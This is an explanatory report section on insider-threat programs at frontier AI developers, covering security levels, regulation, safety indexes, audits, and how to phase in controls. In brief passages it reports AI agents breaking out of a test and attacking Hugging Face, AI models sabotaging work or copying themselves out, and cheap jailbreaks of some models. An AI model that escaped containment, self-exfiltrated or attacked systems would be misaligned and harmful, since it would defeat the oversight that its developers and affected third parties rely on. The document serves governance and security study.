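| Google DeepMind | Security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 |
| Meta | Only a core research team can use a high-risk model | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor | Risk management framework | August 2025 |

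## How outside standards and assessments rate the programs

Outsiders can't judge from a company's own description whether its insider-risk program is strict enough or works. Several standards now mention insiders, and several groups score AI developers on safety. None of the scores below comes from testing a developer's defenses against its own staff.

### What RAND's levels require against insiders

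Each RAND level's requirements depend on which insiders it is meant to stop. The measures in the table come mostly from the version of the levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote for algorithmic secrets. The SL3 row also includes RAND's 2024 advice on model weights. The whole SL1 row and the insiders listed for SL4 and SL5 are inferences from the attackers RAND describes, since intelligence agencies recruit people as well as hack computers.

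| Level | Insiders the defenses should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A former employee whose account still works | Close accounts when people leave |
| SL2 | Little beyond SL1 | Share sensitive research only with the teams that need it |
| SL3 | A disgruntled senior researcher | An insider-threat program, fewer people with access to weights, written compartments with member lists |
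| SL4 | An employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruited or planted | Block even privileged users from other compartments, search people leaving secure rooms |
| SL5 | The same, when a leading state makes the theft a top priority | Nobody belongs to two of the most sensitive compartments, no remote work on protected secrets |

A company can adopt these levels without adopting any particular control. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI developers, notes that Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework uses RAND's "security goals and principles" but not its list of concrete measures. Google can therefore replace an outdated measure with a better one, but if it says it has reached SL3, outsiders have no agreed list to check that against.

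### What the EU code, SB 53 and the White House accord require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most direct rule. Companies that sign it must "protect against insider threats", including AI models that sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company, according to Delaney and colleagues. They must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The AI Act still binds companies that refuse, and they must show that they comply in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

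California's SB 53 is mandatory for large developers. If a developer breaks its own published plan for protecting weights, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text. But Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore comply by promising very little, while one that promises two-party approval for every copy of its weights breaks the law if it skips one approval.

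SB 53 also gives the state little information about thefts. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company may have no duty under this rule to report that a spy stole its model.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."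 The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

The controls Mascellino describes concern what models do, such as hacking systems they shouldn't access. Mascellino mentions no duty to guard against threats from staff, so an auditor could approve all of those controls without checking who can copy the model weights. The structure would still suit an insider-risk program, because a board committee that hears directly from auditors could step in when the chief executive is the source of the risk.

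The US government may also start collecting incident reports. Its Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael in charge of setting up a way to report incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). No one has announced whether a theft by an employee would count.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published its latest index in July 2026. It collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public documents, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai also answered a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

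The table gives the overall scores, which run from 0 to 4.3, and the grades in the two domains closest to insider risk. The last column gives 2025 scores from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management.

| Company | Index score, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B | 35% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | 33% |
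| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | 22% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | — |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | — |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | — |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | — |

None of the 37 indicators is about insider threats. The closest is "risk treatment", which covers how a company contains its models, among other safeguards. Another covers how companies monitor models for misbehavior during internal use, and one on user privacy could in principle cover staff who read users' chats. Three indicators and 16 of the survey questions concern whistleblowing. The index therefore covers how companies treat whistleblowers much more than how they prevent theft by employees, though a good program has to address both.

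A company's insider defenses can have only a small effect on its overall score. The experts may weight indicators as they like, but if they weighted them equally, risk treatment would be a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the total. Raising that indicator's grade from the worst possible to the best would add only 0.18 points, less than half of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

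The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and that it can't independently verify what they do disclose. Anthropic's C+ on the institute's index therefore shouldn't be read as a grade for security.

The index also doesn't cover events after June 3. Since then, Apple has sued OpenAI, prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recorder, and Reuters has published staff complaints about OpenAI's security. These events might lower OpenAI's grade in the next edition. Lowering it because of the recorder would be partly unfair, since OpenAI found the device by sweeping the room, and a company that never sweeps its rooms would have a cleaner public record.

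### SaferAI and other assessments

SaferAI scores frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from other high-risk industries, to 12 companies' frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Treating risks includes security against theft.

The scores are low. According to the March 2026 version of the study, a company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would still score only 51%, nearly triple the median. This suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying one another, but that even their combined promises fall well short of what SaferAI thinks a dangerous industry needs. The 2025 percentages in the table predate SaferAI's July 2026 ratings update and several companies' rewrites of their frameworks.

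One analyst's forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, estimates that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 on RAND's scale, accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and calls xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated non-state thief "very implausible". If the first two ratings were right, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind was ready for a disgruntled senior researcher. But the post calls the OpenAI rating a guess, and the companies had published almost nothing to base it on.

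The best-known earlier assessment, a 2024 report commissioned by the US State Department, relied on interviews instead of documents. The consulting firm Gladstone AI spoke with more than 200 people, including staff at leading AI developers. It reported that many technical staff privately thought their employers couldn't resist a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their technology. Interviews can reveal problems that no company would publish, but these were anonymous, and most people who now work at OpenAI and Anthropic joined later. The report is therefore useful as history but can't support a rating today.

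In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions and measured the cost of reliably getting their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The tests covered misuse by outside users, not by staff, and nobody has publicly compared companies' insider controls by attacking them. FAR.AI could test the models because anyone can buy access to them, whereas a tester needs a company's permission to act as one of its employees.

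### How a strong program can get a low score

Suppose an assessor checks for ten insider controls and gives a company ten points for each one it describes publicly. Company A describes nine, but only four of its controls work. Company B describes three, but eight of its controls work. Company A scores 90 and Company B scores 30, although Company B has twice as many working controls.

Company B may write so little because its security team doesn't want to help thieves, or because its lawyers are concerned that SB 53 turns a published promise into a legal duty. The same law gives Company A a reason to be careful, since it could face penalties for the five controls that don't work. Published promises are therefore better evidence than advertising, but they are still weak evidence about insider controls, because a regulator is unlikely to learn that a company has skipped an approval or left an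 alert unread.

Asking companies directly helps only a little. When the Future of Life Institute asked how much of its safety framework each company had put into practice, Google DeepMind said all of it, Anthropic and Meta said most of it, and OpenAI said the work was in progress. OpenAI may be behind the others or just more candid. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had all five of the emergency-response capabilities on the institute's list, including a live drill in the past year. It got a D- for safety frameworks, largely because it hasn't published one. If its answers are true, Z.ai is more prepared than its grade suggests, but outsiders can't verify them.

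### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 test

OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification, two general security credentials that business customers often ask AI companies for. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm checks a company's controls against criteria for security and sometimes for confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers how the company designed the controls, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. For ISO 27001, a certification body checks that the company has a working system for identifying security risks and choosing controls to deal with them.

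Both cover some of an insider-risk program's routine work. An auditor may ask for proof that the company screened new hires, reviewed permissions and closed departing employees' accounts. An audit is better evidence than a published framework because the auditor looks at records.

But auditors usually check samples, which can easily miss a rare failure. If 500 people left during the year and the auditor checks 25 of them, the auditor has a 95% chance of missing a single account left open by mistake. One failure can be enough for a former employee to take confidential files. Apple says that one used a login bug to download dozens of them.

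The company also decides which systems the audit covers, so it may include the chat service that customers buy and leave out the cluster where researchers train the next model. Neither credential requires a test in which someone acts as a malicious engineer. A company can earn both and still be unable to stop someone with legitimate access from copying the weights.

### Reports, exercises and audits

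Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a report on each major internal model, arguing that it is safe to use. The argument about insider risk has three parts. "Means" covers how much more harm an employee could do with the internal model than with public ones. "Motive" covers vetting, violations of security rules and how many people the company has flagged. "Opportunity" covers who has access, what the company logs and how well its controls perform in tests. Regulators would get the insider material in a separate confidential annex.

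The report would also have to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain anything it leaves out. If an incident undermined the safety argument, the developer would have 14 days to revise it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to explain within 14 days why its controls were still good enough after contractors used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work in April 2026.

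Evidence on motive is the weakest part of the proposal. Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring if the vetting is thorough, but a company that detects nothing will also report a low number. Evidence on opportunity is better because it is testable.

In a simulated insider exercise, the company gives a tester a normal researcher's laptop and account and asks them to get a decoy weights file out without getting caught. Only a few people know about the exercise. The company records whether the tester succeeded, which controls detected the attempt and how long the response took. Delaney and colleagues would include scenarios in which a foreign intelligence service helps the insider.

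One successful exercise is weak evidence that a program works. Even if security staff catch the tester ten times out of ten, the program's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%, because a program with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 30 perfect results, the corresponding miss rate is just under 10%. A company should therefore report how many exercises it ran and how they differed, as well as how many it passed.

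The exercises would also need common rules, since a company could otherwise choose an easy exercise. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier security testing second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits. The paper discloses this, and its independent reviewers knew about it.

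Someone then has to make companies take part. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compared four approaches for AI, rating them by their own judgment.

| Approach | Main checks | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
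|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Audits, in-person inspections, quarterly risk reports, government penetration tests | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-run certification | Outside audits, vulnerability scans, incident reports | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
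| Self-regulation with government help | None required | Low | Low | Low |

The gap between the first approach and the others may be larger for insider risk than it is in these ratings. A vulnerability scan looks for software flaws, which an engineer who already has access doesn't need. Visiting inspectors can ask to see last month's alerts and find out what happened to each. Government testers could run the insider exercise themselves.

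The White House accord is closest to self-regulation, but it adds an outside auditor, which is its most promising feature. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could extend the auditor's job to insider controls without waiting for Congress.

### Objections on cost and exposure

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could slow innovation and keep small firms out. The exercises themselves needn't take much staff time. If each one took two testers three weeks, ten a year would take 60 person-weeks, slightly more than one full-time job. That is a negligible share of working time at a company with 5,000 employees but over 2% at a company with 50. Requirements should therefore depend on how dangerous a company's models are and how large the company is, a principle Mitch and colleagues call proportionality. Fixing what the testers find is likely to take more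 work than the exercises.

The objection about exposure is harder to answer, because an auditor who learns which controls fail is as useful to a spy as a senior security engineer. Under the broad definition, such an auditor is also an insider. The company has to vet auditors, limit what they can open and log what they read. These steps slow the audit and give the company some control over the people judging it.

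Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays and can replace them. A regulator could assign the auditor and bill the company, but this would help only if the regulator had enough experts to recognize a poor audit.

Exercises can also damage trust if they target real employees. If a tester offers an engineer a fake bribe to see whether the engineer reports it, colleagues who hear about it might start to treat every odd approach as a trap set by their own company. It is better to test systems with volunteers who know they are playing a role, though this leaves the company unsure how its staff would respond to a real bribe.

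## In what order to build a program, and what it costs in speed

Audits and simulated attacks can reveal a dozen gaps in an insider-risk program at once, but a fast-growing company has to close them in stages. Some controls work only after others are in place, and building them takes engineers away from work on the next model.

### Which parts depend on which

An alert can't flag anything the company didn't log. Access tiers, which sort systems by how much harm their misuse could do, depend on an inventory of assets. The inventory lists where the company keeps its model weights, training code, research notes and conversation logs, and names a person responsible for each. Without an inventory, a company might lock up the main copy of its weights and forget the copy on a test server.

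A company needs access tiers before it can vet people thoroughly for sensitive roles, because the tiers establish which roles are sensitive. Before it can investigate fairly, it needs written rules that lawyers have reviewed and staff have read. An engineer who used personal cloud storage has a good defense if no rule forbade it, and an investigator who searches a private phone without legal advice may break the law. The company also needs investigators before it sets up alerts, because an alert that nobody follows up protects nothing and would make it look, in a later lawsuit, as if the company had ignored a warning.

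A few parts can start immediately, such as checking new hires' identities and collecting laptops from people who leave. For the rest, suppose the inventory takes one month, and logging and basic access tiers each take two months after that. The written rules and investigation procedure take two months from the start, and the first alerts take one month once everything else is ready. If different people do these jobs in parallel, the alerts work after four months. If one person does them in sequence, it takes eight. Behavioral analytics that needs three months of logs can't start before the end of the sixth month in either case.

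In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recommends a similar order for companies facing attackers who use AI. He starts with commitment from leadership, since every later step takes engineers away from other work. He would introduce AI into alert handling gradually. At first, it would review alerts that staff have already resolved and recommend what to do, while a person makes every decision. It would move on to live alerts as confidence grows, and only then close narrowly defined false alarms by itself. Starting with resolved alerts is sensible because the company can compare the AI's recommendations with its investigators' decisions. But Brockman mainly addresses software flaws and outside hackers, and his steps don't cover vetting or departures.

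### An illustrative company that grows from 300 to 3,000 people

A hypothetical AI developer grows from 300 people to 3,000 in two years, at a steady rate of about 10% a month. Its headcount rises by about 30 in the first month and about 275 in the last, and it passes 1,000 after about a year.

| | 300 staff | 1,000 staff | 3,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Inventory, central logs, written rules, offboarding checklist, two-person approval for weights, no standing access to users' chats, separate repositories for the most valuable training code | Access tiers for all projects, access that expires, vetting by tier, more alerts, decoys, log reviews for everyone who leaves | Behavioral analytics, linked badge and login records, compartments for a few methods, office zones, simulated insider exercises |
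| Owner | One security engineer, with a lawyer and an HR manager on call | An insider-risk manager with two staff, under the head of security | A team of ten, whose head can go directly to a board committee |
| Deferred | Limits on most code and research notes | Behavioral analytics, compartments | Isolated networks for everyday research, searches of people leaving the building |
| Accepted risk | One dishonest engineer could read most of the company's research | Someone could slowly copy files from projects they work on | A recruited researcher could memorize methods they are cleared to see |
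| Staff time | About 0.5% | About 1.2% | About 1.3% |

The staff-time figures include the insider-risk team, the people who approve access requests and the time other employees lose to those requests. The figures for 1,000 and 3,000 staff are based on the assumption that each person makes two requests a month, and that each request takes half an hour of the requester's time and 15 minutes of the approver's. They leave out one-off projects, such as splitting up a repository, and any discoveries researchers miss because they can't see one another's work.

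At 300 people, the company can justify leaving most research open because many employees still know one another and would notice an odd request. By 1,000, more than two-thirds of employees have been there for less than a year, so the company can no longer rely on that. It also needs to start each stage early, because if the next controls take four months to build, the company will be almost 50% bigger when they are ready. Work on controls meant for 1,000 people therefore has to start when the company has about 680.

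When a company accepts a risk, its chief executive should sign a short description of it, with a date for reconsidering it. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the company chose to accept the risk or forgot about it.

The program's ownership can change as abruptly as its size. OpenAI fired members of its insider-risk team and confirmed changes to it, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, which relays a report by The Information. OpenAI may have replaced them or moved the work elsewhere, so this doesn't establish that it weakened the program. But a three-person team that loses two people may also lose its knowledge of open cases and of why each alert exists. The program's owner should write both down, and the board should hear about any cut to the team before it happens.

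### What to build early and what to leave until later

Splitting a monorepo takes more work as projects start to rely on one another's code. Suppose the company has 15 projects when it has 300 staff. That makes 105 possible pairs of projects, and if a tenth of them share code, engineers have about ten connections to untangle. With 3,000 staff and 150 projects, there are 11,175 pairs and about 1,120 connections. At two days per connection, a tenfold increase in the company's size increases the work about 100-fold, from about 20 engineer-days to about ten engineer-years.

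That estimate is too high if most projects connect only through a few shared libraries, because the work then grows roughly in proportion to the company. AI coding agents can also do much of the editing. But people still have to agree on who may read each part, and that takes longer when 150 teams are involved. The invented company therefore separates its most valuable training code when it has 300 people and leaves the rest of the monorepo as it is.

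A late start on logging is even harder to make up for, because the company cannot buy records it never kept. Google could trace Linwei Ding's uploads only because it had kept the logs. Habits also get harder to change as the company grows. Of its eventual 3,000 employees, at least 2,700 will join after it has 300. If the company limits access to model weights before they arrive, they will start work under those limits, and it will not have to take access away later from people who have built their work around it.

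Behavioral analytics works poorly if the company buys it early. At this growth rate, about a quarter of the staff always have less than three months of history. At 300 people, many roles also have only two or three people in them, too few for a useful comparison. If one employee in 1,000 is malicious, a company of 300 has only a 26% chance of employing at least one, so nearly all alerts would be false. A single security engineer would spend the week dismissing them instead of finishing the inventory.

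### The dispute over speed at OpenAI

Will DePue, the researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition keeps leaders from doing this work. DePue wrote on X that it is "more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even against America's greatest adversaries, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters investigation. The claim is plausible because a thief who copies a training method doesn't slow down the company that invented it, so the chief executive may worry less about a foreign copy than about a domestic rival releasing a better model next month.

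In reply to the employees' complaints, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world and that its security program is "identifying risks and responding decisively". Her reply answers the charge that OpenAI does nothing, but not the question of whether it would delay a model to fix a weakness.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI put speed first. Two employees told The New York Times that executives put release dates ahead of their warnings about model tests, and that the company added no security measures afterward. Outside researchers told the newspaper that they had found bugs exposing employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to internal testing tools didn't always get a security review, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026).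 OpenAI says it now reviews these tools periodically.

The reported reassignment in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI's priorities have changed. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of securing the company's internal systems, according to two people. One of them said he moved a quarter of the production engineers to security infrastructure, but that claim rests on a single unnamed source, and it is unclear how many engineers moved or for how long. A product executive can postpone product work himself instead of asking someone else to, but his product deadlines also give him a reason to send the engineers back early.

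Such a move takes a lot of labor. If the quarter were 100 engineers and they stayed for six months, it would use 50 engineer-years, enough to staff a ten-person insider-risk team for five years. Much of the work presumably concerns outside hackers and AI agents, so the comparison shows only how much engineering time it can take to catch up in a hurry.

Weak security has already delayed work at OpenAI. After its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some model work and delayed its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had temporarily slowed some frontier training to strengthen security and monitoring, and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which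 trains a model by rewarding success, was still on hold, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Misbehavior by AI agents caused these delays, so they don't show that theft by an employee would slow a company down, but logs and narrow permissions help against both.

A company can estimate whether a control saves more research time than it takes. A control that slows research by 2% takes about one week a year. If a serious incident would stop work for ten weeks, the control breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of an incident by ten percentage points. A company that puts the total yearly chance at 5% can't justify the control by time saved alone. It would also need to count the harm that a stolen model could do to other people, which is easy to ignore when it is racing competitors. DePue's claim is therefore a better argument for rules that bind every competitor than for any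 one company to neglect security.

### Google's rebuild after the 2009 Aurora attack

Google rebuilt its security after an intrusion known as Operation Aurora. In January 2010, it announced that it had detected an attack from China in mid-December 2009 that led to the "theft of intellectual property" (quoted in Cybereason's *Operation Aurora Part 2*). Virtru's *Operation Aurora and the Path to Google's Zero Trust Model* reports that the attackers obtained administrators' credentials and reached systems holding source code, despite Google's strong outer defenses. Kent Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, later described the attack at a security conference as a story about "how we got it wrong".

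Google's staff were slow to suspect that a state was behind the strange activity they saw. Literary Hub's book extract *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google* describes how they preferred a harmless explanation, a disoriented intern. "We weren't trained to think about spies," recalled Heather Adkins, who directed the information security team.

Google then hired experts from the National Security Agency, built a group to analyze threats and designed new security infrastructure, according to DV Hardware. It also adopted BeyondCorp, according to MakeUseOf's *Operation Aurora*. Under this system, being on the office network is no longer enough to give a computer access to internal services. Google checks the user and the device whenever someone opens one. Google had about 20,000 employees at the time of the attack, and the change took years because so many internal services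 were built to trust anyone on the network. A company of 300 can set up most of its services this way from the start.

AI developers are copying the hiring part of Google's response. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both recruited from US intelligence. Such people know how spies recruit employees. But an investigator who arrives before the company has usable logs will spend the first months asking for them, so the company should set up logging before it hires investigators, or at least at the same time.

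The comparison is limited because Aurora's attackers were outsiders using employees' access. BeyondCorp is good at detecting an unfamiliar device or a stolen password, but Ding was an engineer using his own account. He copied Google's files for almost a year, more than a decade after Aurora. A company can therefore rebuild its defenses against hackers very well and still have most of its insider-risk program left to build.

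### Strict controls on a few assets or moderate controls everywhere

A company with limited staff can start by putting strict controls on a short list of assets, or by spreading moderate controls across all of them. As an invented example, suppose strict controls stop 90% of attempts against listed assets and none against the rest, while moderate controls stop 50% of attempts against any asset.

| Threat | Short list, strict controls | Everything, moderate controls |
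|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Stops 90% | Stops 50% |
| Loss of algorithmic secrets | Stops 90% for listed methods, none for others | Stops 50% |
| Snooping on users | Stops 90% if conversation logs are on the list, otherwise none | Stops 50% |

Strict controls are clearly better for weights, which few people need to copy. For algorithmic secrets, they are better only if the listed methods account for more than five-ninths (56%) of the value at risk, since 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. Companies can't be confident of that, because an odd result in someone's notes may turn out to matter more than the project the company was guarding. An engineer can also memorize a method and leave with it under either strategy, so the real figures for secrets are probably lower in both columns.

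Short lists of what to protect often omit important assets. Executives who list what would hurt the company most to lose will name the weights and the next training method. They may leave out users' conversations, because snooping mostly harms the users. They may also leave out training systems, because someone can corrupt a training run without stealing anything.

Strict controls also slow a company down less if few people need the assets. If 100 people lose 5% of their time, the company loses the work of five people, compared with 30 if all 3,000 employees lose 1%.

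The better plan is to start with strict controls on weights, conversation logs, the few methods that would stay valuable longest, and changes to training systems. The company should also apply the cheapest measures everywhere from the beginning, mainly logging and prompt offboarding, so that it can at least investigate a theft of something the strict controls don't cover. It can add wider limits when it reaches about 1,000 people.

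OpenAI also appears to have started with a short list. It put special controls on unreleased weights, according to Maginative, while Reuters' sources described a monorepo that left many other projects open to ordinary staff. A short list can protect the weights well but leave much of the research exposed for years, so the company needs a date for extending it.

### Introducing controls to skeptical researchers

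A company should try a new control on one or two teams before imposing it on everyone. A team with busy researchers and at least one outspoken skeptic will find more problems than a cooperative team. For the first two weeks, the system can record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. If it would have stopped 40 pieces of legitimate work and nothing suspicious, the security team can fix the rule before it disrupts anyone's work. The company should keep existing protections for model weights in force during the trial.

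The security team should publish how long approvals take, including the slow ones. Suppose 90% of requests take ten minutes and 10% take two working days. The median is ten minutes, but the average is about an hour and three-quarters, and the researchers who waited two days will tell their colleagues. The team could also promise that a second approver will take over if the first hasn't answered within an hour. The system shouldn't approve the request automatically at that point, because a thief could then get access just by waiting.

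Executives need to follow the same rules as everyone else, for practical reasons as well as fairness. They are attractive targets, and their assistants often work through their accounts. An executive who has to request access will quickly notice if the process works badly. If the chief executive needs an exception, the company should log it, set an end date and report it to the board. Otherwise researchers will correctly conclude that the controls apply only to people without power.

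Controls tend to accumulate because nobody wants to have removed one just before a theft. A control that takes each of 3,000 people ten minutes a week uses 500 hours of staff time a week, equivalent to more than 12 full-time jobs. Each control should therefore expire after a year unless its owner can justify keeping it.

A control that has caught nothing in a year may still have deterred a theft, so the company should test it with a simulated theft before removing it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from the security company Cathedral would work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to test its defenses. A similar sprint could include simulated thefts from an ordinary employee's account. If a control misses them, or another control always catches them first, the company can drop it and tell its own researchers how much time they will save.
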